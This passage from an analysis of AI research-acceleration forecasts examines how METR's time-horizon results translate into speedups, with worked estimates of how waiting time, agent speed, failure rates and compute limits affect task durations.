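A forecaster who starts from METR's Anthropic assessment avoids some of these problems, because the figure already reflects the time currently lost to waiting. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) do this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They read METR's results as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, and stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. They now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. To project beyond today's pace, they still have to make an assumption about how strongly compute will limit faster labour.

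Starting from time horizons requires more assumptions. Suppose a forecaster expects the current 27-hour horizon to keep doubling every 3.6 months. It would reach 167 hours, METR's working month, in about nine and a half months. To say how much faster research would then be, the forecaster has to decide:

- how much of a 167-hour task is waiting, and whether METR's label includes it
- how much faster than a person the agent does the active part, which a horizon doesn't measure
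- what happens to the elapsed time when the agent fails
- whether agents will need more or fewer experiments than people
- how many machines will be available, and how long jobs will queue for them

If an agent works ten times as fast as a person but runs the same sequence of experiments, a month-long task that it completes successfully would take 32 hours if 10% of the person's time was spent waiting, and 107 hours if 60% was. If the agent fails half the time and a person has to redo each failed task from scratch, the average time per task rises to 115 hours with 10% waiting and 190 hours with 60%. At 60%, a task would take an average of 23 hours longer than if a person had done it from the start, even though the agent had reached a one-month horizon.

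Longer horizons would reduce these failures, and a perfectly reliable agent would bring the second average down to 107 hours. But even a decade-long horizon couldn't bring it below 100 hours unless the jobs became shorter, fewer or easier to run in parallel.
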